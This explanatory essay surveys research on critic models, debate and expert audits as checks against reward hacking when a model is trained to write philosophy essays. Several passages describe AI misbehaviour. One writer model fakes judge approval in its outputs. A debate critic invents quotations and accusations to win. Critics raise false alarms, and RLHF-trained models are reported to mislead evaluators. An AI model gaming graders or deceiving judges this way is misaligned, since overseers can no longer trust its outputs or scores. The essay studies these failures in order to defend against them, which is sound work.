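A critic can help people audit the writer's essays, advise the grader during training, or serve as an opponent that learns alongside the writer.

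### Helping people find flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Human labellers looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight suggestions from the critic. Some summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had hidden. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with suggestions and 27% without.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They accepted 71% of those made with the critic's help and 73% of those made without it. Labellers with help made more criticisms, both valid (0.96 per summary, compared with 0.62 without help) and invalid.

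Suggestions also lowered the labellers' average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Labellers may have noticed more real flaws, or a list of complaints may have made the summaries seem worse than they were. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unable to tell a misleading criticism of a good answer from a good criticism of a bad one.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT, a stronger critic of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

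CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think that better human reviewers surely exist.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. When people edited its critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques and caught about as many real ones. This is encouraging for audits of essays, but a philosopher would have to spend time rejecting false objections as well as confirming true ones.

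The researchers also had CriticGPT read answers from ChatGPT's training data that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it reported a problem, contractors reread the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In the rest, the problem was absent or too minor to matter much. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave answers rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

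In a harder test, McAleese and colleagues sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems until they had pairs in which one solution worked and the other failed in a way people struggled to notice. Critiques didn't significantly help contractors choose the working solution. The researchers suspect that the critics had too little computing power compared with the large search that had produced the solutions. Training a writer model is also a large search for texts that a grader accepts, so a critic that does well on ordinary essays may do worse on essays written at the end of training.

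### Advising the grader

A developer can instead give the critique to the grader, which reads it with the essay before scoring. If every critique lowers its essay's score by two marks, GRPO removes the effect when it subtracts the group's average. The critic helps only if its objections lower the scores of bad essays more than the scores of good ones.

Asking a model for a critique can bring out flaws that it misses when asked only for a verdict, and the reverse is also true. Saunders and colleagues chose the better of two answers using either the model's own estimate of whether an answer was flawed or the severity of the flaws its critiques identified. The estimates worked better for summaries and a logic task, which suggests that the model had relevant knowledge it didn't put into its critiques. The critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension. In a study by McAleese and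 colleagues, critics caught the inserted bug in about 54% of the cases where a model trained to detect altered code was most confidently wrong.

A critic that stays fixed while the writer trains may offer little protection. In preliminary experiments on mathematics, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that fixed critics gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. The writer could probably learn to produce errors that the critic missed, just as it does with a fixed grader. The paper also cites an earlier study in which criticism without further training helped a judge only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

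### Two debaters and a judge

A critic can keep up with the writer if both learn at the same time. Most research on this idea studies *debate*, in which two models argue before a judge and each earns a reward for winning.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argue for different answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. As the debaters learned to win more often, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a model to argue for an assigned answer without an opponent, which is closer to training a writer against a grader. That model became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate.

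Debate improved the judge's accuracy mainly by presenting arguments for both answers, and rebuttals added little. Accuracy was 68% when the judge read arguments for only one answer and 75% when it read arguments for both, written by models that had never seen each other's arguments. It averaged 77% for debates.

Training with an opponent also seems to have taught more general skills. Arnesen and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-4o, assess the models at different stages of training. Its verdicts on which debaters were more convincing had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For models trained without an opponent, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the original judge's particular weaknesses.

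The fully trained debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as the initial version did. Quotations helped because the judge couldn't see the story. A judge of a philosophy essay already has the whole argument, so debate would instead have to help it understand what it has read.

### Alice, Bob and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent reward hacking. They used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers, but included those answers in the reward in only one run, which served as an upper reference point.

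One model played two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution. As Bob, it read the problem and Alice's solution and wrote a short critique. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then read the problem, solution and critique and decided whether Alice's final answer was correct. Both roles could reason before writing, but neither the judge nor the other role saw this reasoning.

The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each exchange. If *r* is the share in Alice's favour, then

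Alice's reward = r

Bob's reward = 1 − r

If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. Bob therefore scores higher by persuading the judge that the solution is wrong, whether or not it is. The researchers trained both roles at once and left the judge unchanged. For comparison, they trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while the accuracy of the solutions peaked and then fell. With Bob, the reward rose less, and accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed near it. These are the results on problems that the researchers had kept out of training:

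| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with Bob's critiques | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on known answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

This percentage is imprecise, since both differences are small and only one run used known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't collapse, because a developer without known answers wouldn't know when to stop.

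To measure how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same numbers for wrong answers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.63. If it later accepts 69 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.29, although 74% of its verdicts are still right. In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with Bob.

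Without an opponent, Alice learned to imitate the judge, adding comments to its solutions as if the judge had already approved them. Alice did this in about 90% of solutions after 30% of training and in nearly all after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob as its opponent, Alice no longer used these tricks, although it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

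The results also support the earlier argument that testing on new prompts doesn't expose this kind of overfitting. Scores on training problems and new problems were closer together when the reward came from the judge than when it came from known answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the same tricks fool a judge on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more problem-specific.

Part of debate's advantage could be that slower training delayed exploitation. The debate runs used a quarter of the other runs' learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so Alice changed more slowly. But a delay alone wouldn't easily explain the higher peak. Alice and Bob also seemed to stop improving against each other after about 40% of training, and accuracy held up for the rest of the run. The experiment is fairly good evidence that an opponent reduces exploitation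 over runs of this length, though it can't rule out a later decline.

### How Bob exploited the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary experiments without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When Bob can win against any solution, Alice gets almost the same low reward for right and wrong answers and has little to learn from.

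The main runs penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits worked, though with the longest one Bob became more aggressive and occasionally won too easily. Even with a limit, Bob's critiques used bold text and capital letters and claimed that Alice had made a catastrophic, irrefutable mistake. They also raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem concerned real or complex numbers.

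Instructions didn't prevent this. In most of the experiments, the prompt called Bob an "Honest Broker" and required it to confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training, but rarely by the end. Another prompt, which asked for the strongest evidence against the solution, led to the same behaviour.

Bob behaved even worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. He invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Accuracy fell less when Alice could reply to the critique before the judge decided. It then nearly matched the accuracy of debate with the normal judge, although Alice's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations.

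Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard Bob's dishonesty as a failure in itself, because users would see only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a lawyer who has to argue one side as strongly as possible. But they worry that a word limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. This is a bigger problem in philosophy, where an objection may need a distinction and a counterexample to be clear. A critic can write "Premise 2 is false!" in four words, but needs a paragraph to explain well why premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument has moral consequences.

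In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used known answers to reward Bob when the judge reached the right verdict, instead of when Bob won. This made little difference to the problem, and Bob improved only slowly. But when they rewarded Bob directly for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well. Bob could therefore detect many of the errors, and getting the judge to recognise them was harder.

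Some of the dishonesty, such as invented quotations, would be easy to catch. CriticGPT attaches each of its comments to a quotation from the text, and a critic of essays could do the same. A program could then reject any critique that quotes words the essay doesn't contain. But a critic could still quote a sentence accurately and misinterpret it.

### What the judge would decide about an essay

In the mathematics experiment, the judge decided whether a final answer was correct. An essay on free will has no such answer, so a developer would have to ask the judge a different question, such as whether the argument contains a flaw that defeats it.

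A critic's job could be easier with essays than with mathematical solutions in one respect. A mathematical solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, so a judge that accepts the critic's objection may have to solve the problem again to reach a verdict. An essay is judged on the quality of its argument, so a proven flaw in a central inference counts directly against it.

But the verdict itself would be less reliable. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to distinguish persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective fields. The judge can redo a sum if Bob alleges an arithmetic mistake, but may have to rely on how convincing Bob sounds if he alleges that a thought experiment is misleading.

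Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a stronger held-out judge to measure success on tasks without known answers. That would be a useful first test for essays, but Liu and colleagues' writers fooled this kind of judge, so a rising score wouldn't show that debate had worked.

### Why a critic needs a false-alarm rate

A capable critic can object to any philosophical essay. It can question a premise, ask for a definition or complain that the essay ignores an opposing view, and some philosophers would agree with each objection. Saunders and colleagues note that on subjective tasks, every answer may be open to criticism from someone. An objection is therefore weak evidence of a flaw unless the developer knows how often the critic raises similar objections to good essays.

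A critic's *hit rate* is the share of flawed essays in which it identifies the flaw, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good essays in which it alleges a serious flaw that isn't there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays have a serious flaw, and the critic has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. It will correctly report 80 flawed essays and wrongly report 360 good ones, so only 18% of its reports will be right. If half of the essays are flawed, 67% will be right. The same critic can therefore be useful late in training, when unsound essays are common, but mostly waste an auditor's time before that.

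The two rates usually rise together. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones. They controlled this trade-off by generating several critiques of the same code and selecting the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and raise more false alarms. A developer should therefore measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate at several settings, because a critic can achieve a high hit rate by objecting to everything.

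### A test with planted flaws

A developer could measure these rates by having philosophers take essays that other experts consider well argued and change one step in each so that the argument fails. For example, a philosopher might use a key word in two senses, or infer that everyone has the same duty from the premise that everyone has some duty. The length, style and conclusion should stay the same.

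The philosopher also rewrites the same passage in the original, without harming the argument, so that a critic can't detect the flawed version from a change in style. A second philosopher, who doesn't know which version is which, then confirms that only one contains a serious flaw.

The critic reads each version separately. It scores a hit if it names the planted flaw, and a false alarm if it alleges a serious flaw in the matched essay and a philosopher rejects the allegation. The philosopher's check is necessary because the critic may find a real mistake that everyone else overlooked. If the critic only questions a premise that philosophers dispute, the developer should count this separately. With 100 pairs, a hit rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

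A critic meant to advise a grader needs one more measurement. In this hypothetical example, the same grader marks both versions out of ten, first alone and then with help from critic A or critic B:

| Grader's average score | Flawed essays | Matched essays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
| With critic A | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| With critic B | 5.9 | 7.3 | 1.4 |

Critic A lowers the scores of flawed essays more than critic B does, but it lowers the scores of good essays by just as much, so it doesn't help the grader tell them apart. Only critic B would help the writer learn to avoid the flaws.

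The experiments on code support planting flaws instead of only collecting natural ones. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed much more when they had a description of a particular bug. Critics trained without planted bugs also did much worse in automatic tests. Philosophers may disagree even more than programmers about the overall quality of a critique, so asking them whether it identifies a specific flaw should help.

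Planted flaws need to be subtle. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. They also trained models to detect altered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the alterations left no obvious traces.

Even subtle planted flaws may differ from the flaws a writer learns to produce. CriticGPT learned to overlook many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A developer should therefore also test the critic on high-scoring essays from late in the writer's training, and have philosophers judge what is wrong with them.

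### Existing collections of errors

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) collects flawed answers to questions in fields including medicine, science and mathematics, and experts have confirmed the errors. A developer could use it to test a critic before paying philosophers to write new examples. The paper also reports that experts can disagree about where an error occurs even when they know both the right answer and the wrong one. A philosophical version would share this problem. If an essay uses "free" in two senses, one reader might locate the mistake where the meaning changes and another where the conclusion depends on the change.

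The paper used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to decide whether a critic's report matched the experts' description, and it acknowledges that this may introduce bias. Most of the errors didn't come from a model trained to hide them. By 2025, leading models matched or exceeded a conservative estimate of expert performance on most of the datasets, so the collection is now more useful for testing weak judges than strong critics.

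In philosophy, Cooper and colleagues' rated critiques include bad objections as well as good ones, so a developer can use them to test whether a grader recognises a false alarm. To measure how often a new critic raises false alarms, the developer would instead need objections written by that critic.

### Questioning an argument and scoring the defence

A different approach is to ask fixed questions about an argument and assess the answers. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) uses a theory by Douglas Walton and others that divides everyday arguments into types, called schemes, each with its own *critical questions*. For example, one critical question for an argument from analogy is whether the two cases differ in a way that undermines the comparison.

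The method has four steps. First, a model gives a verdict on a moral dilemma and explains it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identifies the main scheme in the explanation and adapts the critical questions to the dilemma. Next, the first model answers the questions. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 use the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria to score whether the premises in these answers are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together adequate grounds for it. Both models also score the defence as a whole.

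Fixed questions limit a critic's freedom to invent objections. The critic asks the same kinds of question about every argument from analogy, good or bad, and the scores depend on how well the model answers. The method also doesn't require a correct verdict, so a utilitarian and an opponent of utilitarianism can both get high scores if they defend their reasoning well.

Henselmans and colleagues tested nine models on 200 dilemmas, examining both the reasoning before each verdict and the explanation after it. A defence failed if it received the lowest score on at least one criterion. The two judges agreed on whether it had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the rest. That figure overstates how closely the judges agreed, because only about 18% of the scored defences failed, and two judges that each failed 18% at random would agree 70% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement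 would be about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The models' failure rates ranged from 1% for GPT-5.4 to 51% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures didn't involve a contradiction, and only 2.1% of the defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. The low-scoring defences were about as long as the high-scoring ones but used words such as "might" and "could" more often, and the models tended to weaken their original claims when questioned.

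When a question exposes a real weakness, a good philosopher narrows the claim. The method can give this response a lower score than a stubborn defence of the original claim, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't assess whether the narrowing was justified. This would be a serious problem if a developer used the scores as a reward, because a writer trained on them could learn never to concede anything.

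The method is safer as a minimum test. According to Henselmans and colleagues, it catches defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. This still depends on the judge models recognising a false premise, and a skilled writer may defend an unsound argument well. Nobody has reported training a writer against these scores, so it is unknown how easily a writer could exploit them.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

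A critic can also fail because it can't find the flaw in an argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. One debater divides a question into many smaller ones and answers them all. Exactly one answer is wrong, but neither debater can work out which one in a reasonable time. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but have no specific mistake to show the judge.

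Similarly, a computer can quickly show that a large number isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. Someone can therefore know that factors exist without being able to name them.

In a philosophical essay, the meaning of a word might shift slightly in each of ten paragraphs. "Free" could begin as "not coerced", become "able to do otherwise", and end as "not caused by anything outside the person". Each change may seem harmless, and a critic that objects to any one of them will sound pedantic. Even if the writer doesn't intend these shifts, training will favour such essays if the grader scores them highly and the critic can't object convincingly.

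The paper proposes to solve this by letting the opponent estimate probabilities instead of finding the mistake. If the opponent gives each of 20 steps a 95% chance of being correct, the expected number of errors is one, even though the opponent can't locate it. To win, the debater who wrote the argument would have to show that one of these estimates is wrong, which it can't do if it can't locate the error either. The paper develops this idea mathematically for debates with several rounds.

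This proposal is theoretical and would be hard to apply to essays. The critic would have to assign lower probabilities to the steps of a bad argument than to the steps of a good one, or it would penalize all long arguments equally. In mathematics, a developer can train a critic to make accurate estimates by comparing them with correct answers, but there is no list of correct answers for claims about free will or personal identity.

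Kenton and colleagues tried what seems like a simpler remedy, making Alice write solutions in short, numbered steps without an opponent, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell more severely. They suspect that the format distracted the model from solving the problem. Numbered premises may still be useful in philosophy, where the conclusion depends more directly on how the writer states them, but this needs a separate test.

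### Whether a critic can learn philosophy from other subjects

Developers have far more checkable errors in code, mathematics and medicine than in philosophy, so they would like to train a critic on those subjects and then use it on essays. But some kinds of manipulation may exist only in philosophy. An essay can build its conclusion into an innocent-looking definition, or describe a thought experiment so that only one reaction seems reasonable, and nothing in a broken computer program closely resembles this. Training on philosophy is also difficult, because experts don't fully agree on what counts as good argument or manipulation.

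One reply is that many flaws in philosophical essays are ordinary ones, such as misquoting an opponent, contradicting oneself, changing the meaning of a word or drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow. CriticGPT was trained on code but also found serious problems in other kinds of answers, which shows that some critical skills transfer. But a reviewer could confirm many of those problems by checking a fact or an instruction, so the result is weak evidence that such a critic would catch misleading definitions.

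Another reply appeals to how people learned to do philosophy. People developed their reasoning largely in situations where mistakes had noticeable consequences, then applied it to questions where mistakes have none. A critic might likewise learn habits such as looking for counterexamples in mathematics and use them in ethics. This shows that transfer is possible, but philosophical judgement may also require abilities that mathematics and programming neither teach nor test.

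A developer could also train the critic on philosophical examples. A critic that can already find errors in code might need only a small number of them, since a few hundred expert ratings greatly improved the judge of critiques described earlier.

The planted-flaw test could help settle how much of a critic's skill transfers from checkable subjects to philosophy. A developer would train one critic only on checkable subjects and another on the same material plus philosophical examples, then compare their hit rates and false-alarm rates for each kind of flaw. If the first critic found invalid inferences as well as the second but missed misleading definitions, the developer would know to collect more philosophical examples of misleading definitions. But the test can include only flaws that philosophers recognise, so it can't measure how a critic would handle an argument that misleads philosophers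 too.

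## Audits by expert philosophers

Nearly every check described so far needs someone who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Philosophers have to write the planted flaws that test a critic, and they have to read essays from a trial run before a developer can set a KL limit. They can also *audit* the trained writer by examining its essays directly.

### Designing the audit

An audit should have the starting model and the trained writer answer the same prompts, because some questions are much easier to write about than others. For each prompt, a philosopher reads the two essays in random order, without knowing which model wrote which essay or how the grader scored them.

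An audit can hide the source of each essay without losing anything. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that human expert authorship is evidence that a text deserves attention, even if a language model could have produced exactly the same words. That may be a good reason to care about authorship when deciding which of a hundred papers to read, but in an audit both essays come from language models and the reader will examine both anyway.

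It is difficult to hide completely which essays came from the trained writer. Cooper and colleagues concealed the source of the critiques in their dataset, but it was often obvious that a model had written one. Someone who reads 50 pairs of essays may notice that half of the essays open with a gracious concession, and guess that the trained writer wrote those. To prevent this, an editor or an unrelated model can rewrite both essays in the same plain style and at about the same length. But an editor who smooths out a paragraph may repair a bad inference without noticing, so someone else has to check that each new version keeps every premise, step and qualification of the original.

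A second group of readers can judge the unedited essays. If philosophers prefer the trained writer's essays 70% of the time as written but only 52% of the time after rewriting, most of the preference was for style.

Readers should also rate the parts of an argument separately from its overall merit. In the hypothetical audit below, one group of philosophers writes out each essay's main premises, then rates how acceptable they are and how well they support the conclusion. Another group rates only overall merit, so that a good general impression doesn't raise the ratings for individual steps.

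| Average rating out of ten | Starting model | Trained writer |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Philosophers: overall merit | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Philosophers: premises | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Philosophers: support for the conclusion | 5.9 | 5.8 |

If the developer had asked only about overall merit, the philosophers would have confirmed about a third of the gain in the grader's score. But they also rated premises and inferences separately, and found the trained writer's premises less acceptable and its inferences no better, so this is a persuasive-but-unsound gain.

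The choice of essays matters too. Because training makes high-scoring essays more common, an audit should include more of them than a random sample would, and correct for this when estimating averages. Suppose the writer produces 1,000 essays, and philosophers read 60 of the 100 with the highest scores and 40 of the other 900. They find a serious flaw in 30 of the 60 and in 8 of the 40. This is 38% of the essays they read, but the estimate for all 1,000 is

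0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%

The developer should sample the starting model's essays in the same way. Even before training, the essays that any grader scores highest include some that it overrates, so a high rate of flaws among the trained writer's top-scoring essays is evidence of overfitting only if it exceeds the rate among the starting model's top-scoring essays.

### What an audit costs

How many pairs philosophers need to read depends on how small a preference the developer wants to detect. If they choose the trained writer's essay in a share *p* of all pairs, the number needed to distinguish this from an even split is about

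pairs = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a preference where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the audit 80% *power*, meaning that it will detect a real preference of this size four times out of five. At ten minutes per essay, a single reader would need the following amounts of time:

| Real preference for one model's essays | Pairs | Reading time |
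|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 261 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 65 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 28 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 16 hours |

Detecting a rate half as far from 50% takes roughly four times as much work. A company that trains language models can afford to audit 194 pairs, but repeating the audit at every checkpoint would be too expensive. Auditing five checkpoints this way to see where exploitation levels off would take more than 320 hours.

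Ten minutes is also optimistic for a whole essay. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short critique of a short text. Some ratings took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the announcement of the dataset's first release. At 30 minutes per essay, 194 pairs would take 194 hours.

The formula is for independent pairs, which these roughly are if each has its own prompt. If the developer uses five pairs per prompt and the verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the audit needs 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as many pairs, or about 350.

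A nearly even split doesn't prove that the two models are equally good. With 194 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a measured preference of 50% is compatible with a real one of 44% or 56%. The premise and inference ratings can help detect a difference, since two essays may be equally attractive overall while one has a much worse argument.

Critics can make an audit cheaper by pointing readers to suspicious passages, but philosophers should still read some essays that no model has flagged.

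### Rating an argument by its parts

An audit is useful only if experts' ratings reflect more than personal taste. The dataset by Cooper and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on this. Its first version contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings by six people. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and cover subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and politics.

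The rubric separates two qualities that readers easily confuse. *Centrality* is how much the position would weaken if the claims under attack were false, and *strength* is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose a position rests on two independent claims, each 50% likely and each enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion is 75% likely. If the first claim were false, it would be 50% likely, a third less, so an attack on that claim has a centrality of 1/3. If the attack halves the claim's probability, the critique's strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength, about 0.17, is the proportion by which the critique reduces the probability of the conclusion.

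Raters often disagreed about how to divide a critique's merits between centrality and strength, because critics rarely specify exactly what they are attacking. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the product of the two ratings.

Under their rules, adding a failed objection to a successful one doesn't lower this product. That makes sense for measuring how much damage a critique does, but a writer rewarded only for the product could keep adding objections until one worked. Other ratings in the rubric would reflect this. *Correctness* is the share of a critique's claims that are true, so false objections lower it, and a separate rating measures whether the critique sticks to a single issue. A critique can also be entirely true and still not damage the position. An audit of essays would need a similar set of separate ratings.

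### How closely experts agree

Cooper and colleagues measure disagreement between two raters with a weighted average of the differences between their ratings:

loss = 0.5 × difference in overall rating + 0.2 × difference in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × difference in correctness + 0.1 × difference in clarity + 0.05 × difference in dead weight + 0.05 × difference in single issue

If the human rater found a critique very unclear, the loss includes only clarity and the overall rating. For the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4's ratings differed from those of the main rater, Emery Cooper, by 0.9 overall, 0.9 in the product and 1 in correctness, so the model's loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Another expert, Chi Nguyen, had a loss of about 0.05.

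Three other experts rated more than a hundred critiques each. The table compares their ratings, and those of GPT-5, with Cooper's first ratings:

| Second expert | Critiques | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model available to the researchers in September 2025, agreed with Cooper less than the experts did. Two features of the comparison probably made GPT-5 look worse. The loss penalises a model for using the scale differently, even if it ranks the critiques correctly. The researchers had also deliberately added critiques that leading models overrated or rated differently from one another.

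The experts disagree with each other enough to affect an audit. If a trained writer's essays improve by 0.05 on this scale, one reader's rating of one essay provides almost no evidence of the improvement, and auditors could detect it only by averaging ratings over many essays.

### What discussion settled

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether the experts disagreed because some of them had missed something. Four people independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others disagreed. Each person's ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from the final average by 0.169.

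The meetings settled nearly all the large disagreements, leaving any two raters at most 0.3 apart. Many had arisen because raters understood a position or critique differently. Others came from careless estimates of how many of a critique's claims were true, and these were usually easy to fix. Even raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree closely on its strength, which supports the dataset's premise that people can agree about arguments while disagreeing about conclusions.

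Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters continued to find each other's interpretations implausible.

Another critique addressed the claim that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. It compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it's strange to call only the second person unfree to walk. The four raters gave it overall ratings from 0.35 to 0.78. They could not settle how convincing the comparison was, because that depended on whether they shared the intuition behind it.

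The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. A critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how fully anyone making such a proposal would already have considered the objection. Writers could prevent this kind of dispute by explaining which objections they have considered and why they reject them.

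If all six people attended both meetings, discussing the 52 critiques took about 45 person-hours, or more than 50 minutes per critique. Rechecking took less time and helped almost as much. Before the meetings, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings, and their average distance from the final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The final average includes her own ratings, which makes both distances smaller than they would otherwise be. She could also consult the best models' ratings while rechecking, but felt that these helped little compared with looking again. An auditor with a limited budget should probably pay for a second look at every doubtful essay and hold meetings only about the largest disagreements.

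The raters also found it harder to agree on ratings in the middle of the scale than near its ends. When they discussed disagreements of less than 0.3 in this range, they occasionally could find no concrete reason for them. Auditors may therefore give more reliable answers when asked whether an argument has a flaw that defeats it than when asked for a mark out of ten.

### A small group of raters

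The raters who agreed with each other are all part of a small group of people who know each other's work. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques herself, and most of the other raters belong to the same project or helped advise it. The project's founders have a particular interest in AI safety and decision theory, and they acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. A specialist in Kant or Aristotle might object to assumptions that everyone in this group shares, and the group's discussions wouldn't reveal that objection. The real philosophers in Shi and Haupt's survey disagreed with one another a great deal.

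The group has since expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes this version, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Researchers can apply for access to it. Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques, so the larger version still depends heavily on one person's judgement.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some random error. In August 2026, the best models were well below this, but the researchers loosely expect some to approach it within about a year. A model could reach a score near 85 partly by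 learning the raters' shared assumptions, so such a score wouldn't show that it judges arguments as well as philosophers in general do.

For an audit, a developer should choose readers from several philosophical traditions and report how often they agree within and across traditions. If only utilitarians accept the trained writer's premises, an average over all readers would hide this.

### Whether training can mislead people

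Experts can agree with one another and still be wrong in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that training can exploit people's judgement. Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on rewards that stand in for human approval, to train models to answer questions about stories and to write programs. They reported that the models became better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks.

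A later paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, 2026), gives reasons to doubt how much this result shows. It reports that the training software cut the stories off so early that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the possible answers and the writer's argument, without any of the story, so its reward could depend on how convincing the argument sounded but not on whether the story supported it. The trained writers chose the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of their answers.

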